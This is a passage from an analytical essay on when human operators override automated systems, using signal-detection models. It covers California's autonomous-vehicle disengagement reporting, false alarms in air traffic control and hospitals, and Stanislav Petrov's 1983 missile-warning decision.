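Under California rules dating from 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on public roads had to report each year how many miles the cars drove and how often they "disengaged", a kind of override. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), a car disengaged when the safety driver took control because of a technology failure or some other concern. The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

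Claims Journal compared the companies in its report on the 2019 figures, putting Waymo at 13,219 miles per disengagement, Cruise at 12,221, Zoox at about 1,700 and Apple at about 118. These figures are hard to compare because the cars were driving on different roads and in different traffic, and the drivers may not have been equally quick to take over.

The threshold alone can greatly change such a ranking. Suppose three companies have identical cars, their safety drivers have the plant operator's sensitivity (a d′ of 2), and a failure occurs in one of every hundred cases. The companies differ only in the penalty a driver faces for an unnecessary takeover.

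| Driver's cost of an unnecessary takeover | Takeovers per 10,000 cases | Failures missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,670 | 16 |
| 10 | 200 | 56 |
| 100 | 15 | 90 |

If each case covers the same distance, the company whose drivers are most reluctant to take over will report more than 100 times as many miles per disengagement as the company whose drivers are most willing to. The first company's cars are no better, and its drivers let through more than five times as many failures.

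The engineer Philip Koopman argued in *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements* (2020) that counting disengagements penalises companies that tell their drivers to take over early. If a company's next round of funding depends on its numbers, its managers may persuade themselves that borderline cases are safe enough not to need intervention. In one of his hypothetical examples, a test car is about to run a red light late at night. The driver, who has orders to keep disengagements low, sees no cross traffic and does not intervene.

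Companies can also reduce the number of takeovers they report after a test. Koopman imagines a company that reports a takeover only if a simulation shows that the car would otherwise have hit something. This rule would leave out cases where the car would have missed a pedestrian by 10 or 20 feet, which seems reasonable, but also cases where it would have missed by an inch. Filtering could take some pressure off drivers, because cautious takeovers would no longer count against them, but it would also hide serious errors by the car.

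He said he was not accusing companies of doing any of this deliberately, and his examples are invented. Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, came closer to describing what drivers feel. He told a reporter that judging companies by disengagement rates creates an "odd incentive" and puts the drivers under pressure, but he gave no figures or incidents. Nobody in this debate has compared how readily safety drivers took over with and without public reporting.

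Companies with poor or misleading figures also had an interest in discrediting the metric. Waymo and Cruise criticised it, although they had the best numbers of the four companies above. The transportation lawyer Jim McPherson told the same reporter that some of the objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous", because companies were not properly explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. Claims Journal noted that the reports were also the American public's only standardised measure of the technology.

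California adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect immediately and others later (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). They replace disengagement reports with reports on several other measures, including system failures, hard braking and immobilised driverless cars. A takeover now counts as a system failure only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevented the system from driving reliably.

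The DMV's reasons partly match Koopman's objection. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the old rule covered precautionary and routine takeovers and did not provide "meaningful safety insights". The department wants the new data to reflect the system's performance and not "conservative safety practices". It also agreed with companies that overreporting routine events was a burden, as it had already done in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. But it does not say that the old reports made drivers less cautious. The change is therefore evidence that the department found the count uninformative, but only weak evidence that the count affected anyone's threshold.

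In principle, the new definition should remove most of the penalty. Suppose again that the driver loses 9 for each counted takeover. If every takeover counts, her β* is 10.9, as it was for the plant operator when the regulator counted only her stops. If only takeovers from a failing system count, she again loses 1 for an unnecessary one and 9 for a needed one. Her payoff ratio is then 1/91 and her β* is about 1.1, close to the 0.99 she would have with no count.

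This depends on who decides whether the system was failing. Once the driver has taken over, nobody sees what the car would have done, and the company filing the report has a reason to call a doubtful case precautionary. The incentive to keep the number low may therefore shift from the driver to the staff who classify the events. That would be safer for people on the road during the test, but it could lead the regulator to overrate the car. The number will matter because companies applying for certain changes to their driverless testing permits must report the previous year's system failures.

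The measure of hard braking is more difficult to manipulate by relabelling. As proposed in February, it covers braking that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. If that includes braking by the safety driver, the measure would reward drivers for acting sooner, because an early, gentle takeover would not count but a late emergency stop would. However, the California DMV dropped a proposed requirement for companies to describe the cause of each braking event, because collecting the descriptions would take too much work. That leaves less of the kind of detail McPherson wanted.

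### Tesla's test drivers

Tesla trained some of its test drivers to have a very high threshold for taking over. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving test driver* summarises a Business Insider report based on interviews with nine people who had worked on Project Rodeo, an internal programme. Its "critical intervention" drivers learned to take over only to prevent a crash. They let cars roll through red lights, swerve into other lanes and break speed limits, and said that supervisors encouraged them to avoid taking over. One driver recalled braking just as the car lunged at a cyclist, who jumped off his bike in terror, and said the team's response was that this had been "perfect".

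Tesla's engineers said that waiting gave them more data, because the car drove itself for longer. In the payoff matrix, this makes leaving the system alone more valuable, even when it is failing. If an uninterrupted case is worth 9 in data and the other payoffs are the same as the plant's, β* is 10.9, the same as if the company had given the driver a penalty of 9 for every takeover. The takeovers alone would not distinguish the two cases, but the drivers' accounts and the internal documents that Business Insider saw suggest that drivers were instructed to wait.

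California's count of disengagements is unlikely to be the cause, because the state's reports cover only systems at Level 3 or above on the industry's scale of automation. Tesla's supervised software is Level 2, which means the driver is still responsible for watching the road.

The instruction also changed what the drivers were looking for. An ordinary safety driver might count it as a failure if the car is about to run a red light, whereas these drivers were waiting for an imminent collision. The evidence is much clearer by then, but the driver has less time to act on it. At 35 miles per hour a car travels about 16 metres a second, so a driver who waits one more second to be sure has about 16 metres less in which to stop.

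None of the nine people interviewed reported having been in an accident. This is some evidence of their skill, but nine interviews are too few to show how often this kind of testing leads to a crash. The cyclist also had not agreed to take part. Waymo reportedly does similar work with dummies in closed environments, where a missed override does far less harm. A company can then let the car's mistakes continue in order to collect data, without exposing the public to them.

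## How earlier false alerts change the response to the next one

An operator may leave a failing system alone because she fears a penalty or because many earlier alarms were false. In the cry-wolf effect, earlier false alerts make people respond to true ones more slowly or less often. The effect often appears in laboratory experiments, but it did not appear in the most direct field study of air traffic controllers.

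### Why good alarms are usually wrong

Suppose the chemical plant installs an alarm that sounds in 95% of failures and in 5% of sound cases. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are stuck valves and 9,900 are sound controllers, so the operator hears 95 true alerts and 495 false ones. The alarm's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are true, is 95/590, or 16%. In general,

positive predictive value = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

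where p is the base rate, H is the share of failures that set off the alarm, and F is the share of sound cases that do. If valves stuck only once in 1,000 cases, fewer than 2% of the same alarm's alerts would be true.

The alarm is still a good detector. It classifies 95% of cases correctly and has a d′ of 3.3, compared with 2 for the operator reading her thermometer. Sound cases outnumber failures by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on sound cases makes most of its alerts false.

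The designer could make the alerts more believable by raising the alarm's threshold. Raising it until half the alerts were true would make the alarm miss 19% of failures instead of 5%. This would increase the organization's loss from about 1,000 to 1,950 per 10,000 cases if the operator stopped the controller at every alert and at no other time. At the plant's costs, the lower threshold, at which five alerts in six are false, is close to the best one.

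Designers of air traffic alarms reason in the same way. American controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will soon come too close, and a minimum safe altitude warning when it predicts that one will fly too low. According to *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), these alarms are set to go off on little evidence because a missed conflict could end in a collision, while an unneeded instruction to a pilot does much less harm.

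The alerts also have to come early enough for the controller to decide, the pilot to respond and the aircraft to turn. In one example, two aircraft are heading for the same point from opposite directions, but one is due to turn away in 12 seconds. The software has no information about the turn, so it issues a false alert that a short wait would have prevented. But if it always waited, some true alerts would come too late.

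This reasoning assumes the operator will respond to the alarm. Suppose the plant operator has no thermometer and an unnecessary override costs her 100. She should act only if at least half of the alerts are true. She would therefore ignore the sensitive alarm, and the organization would lose 10,000 because every failure would go unchecked. She would respond to the stricter alarm, which would cut the loss to 1,950. The best setting for an alarm therefore depends on the penalties its user faces.

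Robert Sorkin and David Woods showed in *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985) that a person with an alarm may outperform a person without one only if the alarm's false-alert rate is fairly low, according to Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007).

### One threshold after an alert and another after silence

Sorkin and Woods treated the alarm and the operator as two detectors in series. The alarm gives its output, and the operator then makes the final decision using that output and her own observations. Meyer and Kuchar cite a 1985 paper by Robinson and Sorkin, *A contingent criterion model of computer assisted detection*, for the point that the alarm's threshold and the operator's have to be determined together.

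As with the warning lamp, an alert lowers the threshold the operator should apply to her thermometer, and silence raises it:

threshold after an alert = β* × F / H

threshold after silence = β* × (1 − F) / (1 − H)

With the organization's β* of 0.99, these come to about 0.05 after an alert and 19 when the alarm is silent. After an alert, she should stop the controller unless the thermometer reading is at least 19 times more probable under a sound controller than under a failing one. That means stopping at any overshoot above 3.3 degrees, which is below a sound controller's average. If the alarm is silent, she should wait until the overshoot reaches 7.7 degrees before stopping it.

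The table assumes that the thermometer's noise is unrelated to the alarm's errors. An override still means stopping the controller.

| Operator's cost of an unnecessary override | Threshold after an alert | Threshold after silence | Failures caught | Organization's loss per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 (3.3 degrees) | 19 (7.7 degrees) | 96% | 800 |
| 10 | 0.5 (5.0 degrees) | 190 (9.4 degrees) | 86% | 1,480 |
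| 100 | 5.2 (6.7 degrees) | 1,880 (11.2 degrees) | 54% | 4,610 |

An alarm that is usually wrong can still justify a response. With only the alert to go on, the operator would lose the organization 16 on average by ignoring it (a 16% chance of losing 100) and 0.84 by stopping the controller. But if she faces a personal penalty of 100 for a needless stop, her threshold after an alert is above 5, so she acts only if the thermometer also clearly indicates a failure. She then stops only 54% of failures, although the alarm detects 95% of them.

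The silence threshold is about 360 times the alert threshold in every row. Meyer and Kuchar explain that this ratio depends only on the quality of the alarm, not on the payoffs or the person's own sensitivity. In the experiments they review, people used different thresholds after an alert and after silence, but the gap was usually too small. If the plant operator moved each threshold only half as far as she should, on a logarithmic scale, the organization would lose about 1,180 even with no penalty, compared with about 1,000 if a machine stopped the controller at every alert.

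People can also give an alarm too much weight. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) found that participants in a simulated production task partly adjusted to how informative a warning was, but kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment.

### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

If the alarm is her only evidence, an operator with a personal cost of C for an unnecessary override should act on an alert when its positive predictive value exceeds C/(C + 100). The plant's alarm has a positive predictive value of 16%, so she should act on it only if C is below about 19. At a cost of 100 she does best to ignore every alert, as the lamp operator did at a cost of 10. Her response is excessive only if she ignores alerts that are worth acting on at the costs she faces.

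Earlier false alerts should affect her next decision only if she is unsure how good the alarm is. If she knows that 16% of its alerts are true, ten false ones in a row are no reason to change her mind, because any ten alerts have a 17% chance of all being false.

Suppose instead that she starts out 90% confident in the alarm, but thinks it might be sounding at random, with only 1% of its alerts true. After ten false alerts in a row, her confidence should drop to 63%, and she should put the chance that the next alert is true at about 10.5%. If she shares the organization's costs, she needs a chance of only about 1% to respond, so she keeps responding. With a personal cost of 10 she needs 9.1%, and her estimate falls below that after the thirteenth false alert in a row, though neither the personal cost nor the run of false alerts would have stopped her alone.

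False alerts can also make an operator stop paying attention, which is different from raising her threshold. If her threshold has risen, she still checks the thermometer after an alert and presses stop if the reading is high enough. If she no longer notices the alarm or no longer checks, even an extreme reading has no effect.

Allendoerfer and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an accident investigation found that someone at an air traffic facility had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape, presumably because the noise was annoying. Even controllers who were willing to act on a warning might not have heard it.

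An alert can also sharpen attention. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto (1995) whose data suggested that people's sensitivity differed depending on whether an alert was present, possibly because an alert prompts them to look more carefully. If false alerts weaken this response, the operator loses sensitivity when she most needs it.

### Laboratory evidence for the cry-wolf effect

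The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz gave the effect its name in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In his experiments, he warned people of an unpleasant event such as an electric shock, cancelled it, and then warned them again. They showed weaker signs of fear the second time, but they had no system to override, so the experiments did not test how false alerts affect override decisions.

In *System operator response to warnings of danger* (1995), David Getty, John Swets and colleagues gave people warnings that interrupted another task and varied the proportion that were true (the positive predictive value). People responded more slowly when that proportion was lower. Some delay may be sensible when most warnings are false, because responding takes time away from the other task.

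In a 1995 study by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the share of alarms that were true, another example of probability matching. The others responded to nearly all the alarms or hardly any.

Matching can greatly increase losses when each miss causes a large loss. If the plant operator had no thermometer and responded to a random 16% of alerts, she would catch about 15 failures in 100, and the organization would lose about 8,550. Responding to every alert would reduce the loss to about 1,000. The students had much less at stake, so the experiment does not show that a plant operator would match as closely.

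### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

False alerts and missed failures should affect the operator differently. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on alerts, from reliance, which is trusting silence enough to attend to something else. An operator's compliance should depend on how often alerts are true, and her reliance on how often silence means nothing is wrong. If the two are independent, frequent false alerts from an alarm that never misses should make her slower to act on alerts without making her watch the gauge while the alarm is silent.

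Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this prediction on 32 students. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while monitoring a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. Each student completed 80 test trials, half with a failure. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right on 60% of trials. The students with imperfect aids knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

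| Aid | True alerts | False alerts | Failures the aid missed | Seconds to report a failure | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alerts | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 | 2.61 |

Frequent false alerts clearly reduced compliance. When a failure triggered an alert, students whose aid often gave false alerts took about four times as long to report it as students with a perfect aid. They were also slower than students who had to find failures with no aid. But they didn't ignore the alerts. They reported 93% of the failures and wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alerts.

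The false alerts mainly reduced the students' sensitivity. Their d′ was about a third lower than with no aid, while β did not differ significantly between the groups. The agreement rates imply a c of about −0.5 for the students who heard many false alerts and −0.1 for those with a perfect aid, so if anything, the false alerts made students readier to report a failure. The delay suggests that they stopped to check the gauge, but under time pressure and with a second task to do, they often misread it.

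False alerts also seemed to reduce reliance. This aid never missed a failure, so students could safely ignore the gauge when the aid was silent. Yet before any alert or failure, their average tracking error was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or none. Misses affected only reliance. Students whose aid often missed failures tracked less well than those with a perfect aid, but responded just as quickly when an alert sounded.

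The result for reliance has another explanation, though. The aid prone to false alerts sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. A student who expected an alert within seconds, and knew she would have to check it, had good reason to look at the gauge beforehand. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because looking early should have made decisions faster, and decisions were slower. But the gauge was hard to read and kept changing, so an early look may not have saved much time. Each group also had only eight students.

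Other experiments give conflicting results on how separate compliance and reliance are. Dixon and colleagues report that an earlier eye-tracking study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues), found that false alerts drew people's attention towards the gauges behind the alarm, but the study had too little statistical power for a strong conclusion. *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2021) cites a 2009 study by Rice in which false alerts and misses each reduced both compliance and reliance.

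Ruskin and colleagues also describe experiments in which errors by one aid made people lose trust in as many as seven others. This is clearer evidence of an excessive reaction, because the other aids were still working perfectly. One bad alarm could therefore make a whole panel of alarms less useful to an operator.

Wickens and Colcombe found that performance can be better when an alarm gives more false alerts. Student pilots did a simple tracking task while an alarm that was right about 75% of the time warned them of approaching aircraft. In the first experiment, the alarm gave as many false alerts as misses. In the second, with 12 different pilots, it gave four false alerts for every miss. The second group tracked better, and its d′ for detecting conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the first group. The false alerts slowed responses by about a second, but only under some conditions.

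This is weak evidence against the cry-wolf effect, because the share of alerts that were true barely changed. With the simple on-off alarm, 78% of alerts were true in the first experiment and 72% in the second. About half of the approaching aircraft were real conflicts, so most alerts were true even when the alarm went off easily. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the effect could be much larger where dangerous events are rare. They also could not fully explain the large gain in sensitivity.

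### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

The best field test compares air traffic centres with different rates of false alerts. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used aircraft tracks around 495 conflict alerts to determine which alerts were true and how controllers had responded. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), covers 497 alerts at five facilities and reports that 47% were false.

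Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they left more true alerts unanswered. They did not respond more slowly either. Many had changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

The payoff model predicts much the same result. Even at the centre with the most false alerts, 42% of alerts were true. If the alert were a controller's only evidence, ignoring it would make sense only if an unnecessary instruction were nearly three quarters as bad as a missed conflict. The study is therefore good evidence that a false-alert rate of around half does not, by itself, make controllers ignore true alerts, but it provides little evidence about alarms that are nearly always wrong.

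Allendoerfer and colleagues found many more alerts that controllers did not need when they compared radar data with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings.

| Alert | No response, en route | No response, terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert | 62% | 44% |
| Low-altitude warning | 91% | 61% |

None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, in which aircraft come closer to each other or to an obstacle than the rules allow. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) uses these percentages as its estimate of unnecessary alerts. The 2007 report also counts alerts that sounded after the controller had already responded, as happened for 67% of the aircraft that received a response to a conflict. It estimates that as many as 87% of en route conflict alerts were of no use.

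The 87% figure is not a false-alert rate, because it can include redundant alerts about real danger, such as when a controller is already separating two aircraft as the alert sounds. This is one reason the estimate can be so much higher than the 45% to 47% in the studies by Wickens and colleagues. Many of the unanswered alerts also involved flights controllers had arranged in advance. In en route conflict alerts, 52% of the aircraft were in a special category, such as military flights in reserved airspace.

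Allendoerfer and colleagues also argue that the alerts are too unreliable to help much, since earlier research found that people do better without an aid that is less than 70% reliable. But in that research, reliability is the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly. The plant's alarm is 95% reliable by that measure, even though only 16% of its alerts are true. A high share of nuisance alerts therefore does not show that an alarm is less than 70% reliable.

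The data from Allendoerfer and colleagues also cannot rule out a cry-wolf effect. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in their wider sample led to an operational error, so they had no case in which a controller ignored an alert and harm followed. Given the sample size, the true rate of operational errors could still be as high as about one in 500 alerts. When a controller's first instruction came after a conflict alert, the median delay was 88 seconds. They think controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed, but the delay could also reflect distrust.

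Accident investigations suggest that controllers do sometimes fail to respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cited 11 cases between 2002 and 2006 in which controllers failed to notice an alert or act on it properly. But investigators look at cases that ended badly, so these 11 do not show how often controllers miss a true alert, or whether earlier false alerts were the cause.

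The collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people, is also hard to classify as a cry-wolf case. The first conflict alert came 26 seconds before an army helicopter and an airliner collided (NTSB, 2026). According to *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), a recording picked up the alert a few seconds later, and the controller asked the helicopter crew within two seconds whether they could see the jet. He then told them to pass behind it, but they did not receive the whole instruction. They replied that they had the jet in sight, and he approved their request to keep clear of it visually.

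The controller recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan, so the alert may not have prompted his question. Either way, he did not ignore the danger. In another presentation, the NTSB (2026) notes that conflict alerts were common at the airport and calls desensitization "a concern". Familiarity with the alerts may have made his response less forceful, but the timing gives no direct evidence of this, and he was also handling 12 aircraft.

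Some alarms are false much more often. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined 315 conflict alerts generated over 11 months in West African upper airspace. Experts judged 313 of them false, so the positive predictive value was 0.6%. In a survey of 26 controllers, 73% said that false alerts increased their workload and 38% said that false alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. The survey relied on self-reports and did not measure how controllers responded to the two true alerts. A cry-wolf effect would be most likely in this kind of airspace, but two true alerts are too few to test for one.

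### Hospital alarms and why the results differ

Hospital studies do find slower responses. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (2015). They counted a patient alarm as non-actionable if it was wrong or called for no treatment or consultation. Non-actionable alarms made up 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward. Nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more of these alarms in the previous two hours.

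A nurse with many alarms may also have sicker patients and less time, so part of the delay could come from workload. Because so few alarms called for action, the study mainly measured delays that did no harm. It supports the idea that recent false alerts slow people down, but it does not show how much longer a child in danger would wait.

Allendoerfer and colleagues cite even lower response rates in operating rooms. In one study, up to 75% of alarms were false or a nuisance, and in another, anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of alarms. But an anaesthetist is beside the patient and may already know why the alarm is sounding. A low response rate is therefore weaker evidence of neglect there than on a ward, where the nurse may be in another room.

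The same difference could explain why controllers seem to resist the cry-wolf effect, since they watch the traffic continuously and can often judge an alert at once. Suppose two plant operators both have a personal cost of 10 and use the best threshold after an alert. One reads a very good instrument, with a d′ of 3, and responds to 96% of true alerts but only 10% of false ones. The other has a d′ of 1 and responds to 88% of true alerts and 56% of false ones. If controllers, like the first operator, can dismiss most false alerts and still respond to nearly every true one, a busy air traffic centre would show the pattern that Wickens and colleagues found, with more unanswered alerts but no more unanswered true ones.

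Another of their findings only partly fits this explanation. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alarm's silence, as the two-threshold model predicts for people who cannot see the situation well themselves. But they were also less likely to comply with its alerts, when the model predicts more compliance. They may have needed longer to see what the alert was about, or doubted alerts they could not confirm for themselves.

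Controllers can also check most alerts by looking at the screen, while a ward nurse may have to leave another patient and walk down a corridor. If each check takes more effort and only one alarm in a hundred requires action, a nurse may be better off delaying the check even if she trusts the monitor exactly as much as it deserves. The wards and the control centres differ in all these ways, so comparing them cannot show how much of the nurses' delay came from lost trust.

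## Petrov and the missile warning of 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, received a warning of a nuclear attack and, unlike an air traffic controller, had no quick way to check it. He rejected the warning, which turned out to be false. He looks like a counterexample to the idea that penalties keep operators from overriding a system, because he overruled a highly rated one at some risk to himself.

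### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov was in command overnight at Serpukhov-15, a military settlement near Moscow. It controlled Oko, a set of satellites that watched American missile fields for launches. Radars around the Soviet Union's borders could already give its leaders perhaps 15 minutes to respond to an attack. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellites had joined the warning network only that year, to extend this time to about 30 minutes. Petrov's centre was responsible for validating the satellites' warnings.

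Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a screen showed the word "launch". The system then reported four more launches, and the display changed to "missile strike". The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. In an interview for BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov remembered sitting frozen for several seconds. He then phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a system malfunction. After 23 minutes nothing had hit the Soviet Union, and he knew he had been right.

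Accounts differ on whether Petrov reported anything. The BBC article describes the phone call but also states that he decided not to tell his superiors about the launches. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, also writes that he kept the warning to himself. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", and infer from his later account that the General Staff was calling him for information. These accounts are consistent if he spoke to headquarters but described the alarm as a fault, not an attack.

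Almost everything known about what happened in the room comes from Petrov himself. The think tank Chatham House based its case study mainly on his published interviews, because the Soviet Union kept the incident secret. Accounts of the rating on the console, the phone call, the long wait and his reasons all rest on his memory, and he gave the best-known interviews 16 and 30 years later, when he knew that the warning had been false. Some support comes from Yuri Votintsev, the general in charge of missile defence, who described the incident in his memoirs in the 1990s. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who co-wrote the 2000 article, sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account and points to a semi-official Russian history that mentions a serious false alert in 1983, though it gives the month as July.

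Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden and colleagues worked out that the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 km up, and that a line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana pointed at the sun just as the alarm sounded. The designers had chosen a grazing view of the missile fields so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light. But near the equinox, high clouds could reflect sunlight straight into the infrared sensors. Different clouds would have lit up one after another, which would explain why the launches appeared in sequence. Forden and colleagues call this a guess, but note that the Soviet Union apparently began using a second satellite with a different viewing angle the next year.

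In Chatham House's account, Petrov checked readings from other Oko satellites and found that they matched. This is hard to explain if a reflection caused the warning, because a satellite elsewhere in its orbit should not have picked up the same reflection. Either the match came from a fault in the shared computers or the detail is wrong.

Petrov said that Votintsev first praised him and promised him a reward. Investigators then questioned him repeatedly, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for equipment that the military had rushed into service. He received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook, but no punishment for the decision. He never got the reward, and in 2004 he explained that decorating him would have meant blaming the system's developers.

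### Rejecting a warning as a detection problem

As with any warning system, the signal was a false alert, and overriding meant rejecting the warning.

| | The warning is a false alert | The attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov rejects the warning | Needed override | Unnecessary override: he dismisses a real attack |
| Petrov confirms the warning | Missed override: he endorses a false alert | Justified restraint |

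A warning with the top reliability rating could still be unlikely to be true. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any one night was 1 in 10,000, or nearly 4% a year, and that the satellites would detect 99% of attacks. A warning would then be 99% likely to be true only if the system gave a false one about once in a million nights, or once in 2,700 years. If it gave a false one every thousand nights, or about every three years, a warning would have only a 9% chance of being true.

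Nobody could have used Oko's record to tell these two systems apart. Oko had been in service for about a year, and even the worse system would have had a 69% chance of giving no false warnings in a year.

Petrov doubted the warning for three main reasons. He expected an American attack to begin with a massive strike, but the screen showed only five missiles. No other source confirmed them. He also knew the system was new and unreliable. According to Chatham House, 12 Oko satellites had already failed, and he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer.

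The table uses invented numbers to show how this evidence could outweigh the alert, even starting from the assumption most favourable to the machine, a 99% chance that the attack was real. Each factor is a likelihood ratio in favour of a false alert, except the figure for the new system, which corrects the starting assumption but works in the same way.

| Evidence | Assumption | Factor | Chance that the warning is false |
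|---|---|---|---|
| The alert at face value | – | – | 1% |
| New, unreliable system | False warnings are ten times as common as the designers think | 10 | 9% |
| Only five missiles | Half of false warnings show so few, but only 2% of real attacks | 25 | 72% |
| No radar confirmation yet | Certain if the warning is false, 80% likely in a real attack | 1.25 | 76% |

The number of missiles affects the result most, but the weight it gets depends on a belief about American strategy that Petrov could not test. If 10% of real attacks would show so few missiles at first, perhaps because more were about to follow, the final figure falls from 76% to 39%.

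Radar silence counts for little in the table because ground radars could not see a missile until it rose above the horizon, roughly 15 minutes after the satellites would have detected it. In the first few minutes, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real. Silence once the missiles were due to appear would have been much stronger evidence. If the radars would by then have detected 95% of real attacks, the probability that the alert was false would rise to 98%. But waiting for that evidence would have used up the extra warning time that the satellites existed to provide. The BBC article describes the people who told Petrov they saw nothing as satellite radar operators, so it is unclear whether they were watching for missiles over the horizon or had some earlier view.

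Petrov also found the warning suspicious because it was so strong. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that it could have passed them all under the conditions that night. An extreme reading can point to a fault, as with the plant operator's gauge when the failing curve is wide. If a fault was twice as likely as a real attack to produce a perfect score, the probability of a fault rises from the 76% in the table to 86%.

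The five reported launches were also not independent evidence. If sunlight on clouds caused one false detection, it was likely to cause more within minutes, so the later detections added much less evidence than they seemed to. The display still changed from "launch" to "missile strike" as they accumulated. Petrov instead took the total as a sign of a false alarm, because five missiles were far too few for the attack he expected.

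Petrov's decision must have been less tidy than this reconstruction. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that he'd had "a funny feeling in my gut", and people asked for their reasons years later tend to remember the ones that turned out to be good.

### What even odds imply

In 2013 Petrov put the odds at 50-50 and said he had never been sure that the alert was false. If he started out 99% sure that the attack was real and ended at even odds, he must have treated the rest of the evidence as 99 times as probable under a false alert as under a real attack. That is less than the factor of about 310 in the table, but he would still have given his doubts a great deal of weight.

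At even odds, the evidence no longer favours either answer, so the choice depends on the payoffs, as in the formula for β*. Petrov should reject the warning if endorsing a false alert would be worse than dismissing a real attack, and confirm it if the reverse is true.

Suppose a nuclear war started by mistake costs 1,000,000, and that a false alert endorsed by Petrov has a 1 in 2 chance of starting one. Endorsing it then costs 500,000 on average. Dismissing a real attack costs less in this example, say 100,000, because the missiles are already on their way and the loss is the warning time. He should reject the warning whenever the chance that it is false exceeds

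100,000 / (100,000 + 500,000) = 17%

Even odds are well above that threshold. But an officer who thought the worst outcome was the Soviet Union being destroyed without being able to strike back might set the penalty for dismissing a real attack at 1,000,000. His threshold would then be 67%, so at even odds he should confirm the warning. Two officers with the same evidence and estimate could therefore give opposite answers without either reasoning badly.

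Petrov also had more than two possible answers. If he thought the odds were even, the most informative report would have been that the satellites showed five launches, that he saw signs of a fault, and that he couldn't tell whether the launches were real. Headquarters could have combined this with the radar data. By reporting a malfunction, he gave his superiors a firmer answer than his estimate supported. A less certain report might have seemed riskier, though, if he feared that they would hear only the word "launches".

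### Podvig's correction

Podvig has since argued against the popular assumption that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles if Petrov had confirmed the warning. He thinks Petrov made a good call under stress and deserves the praise for it, but did not literally prevent a nuclear war.

Podvig's main point is that Soviet planners built their forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with the missiles and submarines that survived. He argues that people assume the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning, firing as soon as sensors reported an attack, because the United States had that policy. He adds that the Soviet Union's geographical position made launch on warning impossible, even with satellites to back up the radars.

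During the 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing for another option, launch under attack. Even a well-coordinated strike cannot hit every target at the same moment, so some missiles could take off after others had been hit. But under either plan, Soviet forces would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory. A warning from the early-warning system could lead the General Staff, with the political leadership, to issue a preliminary command, which readied the forces to retaliate but did not launch any missiles.

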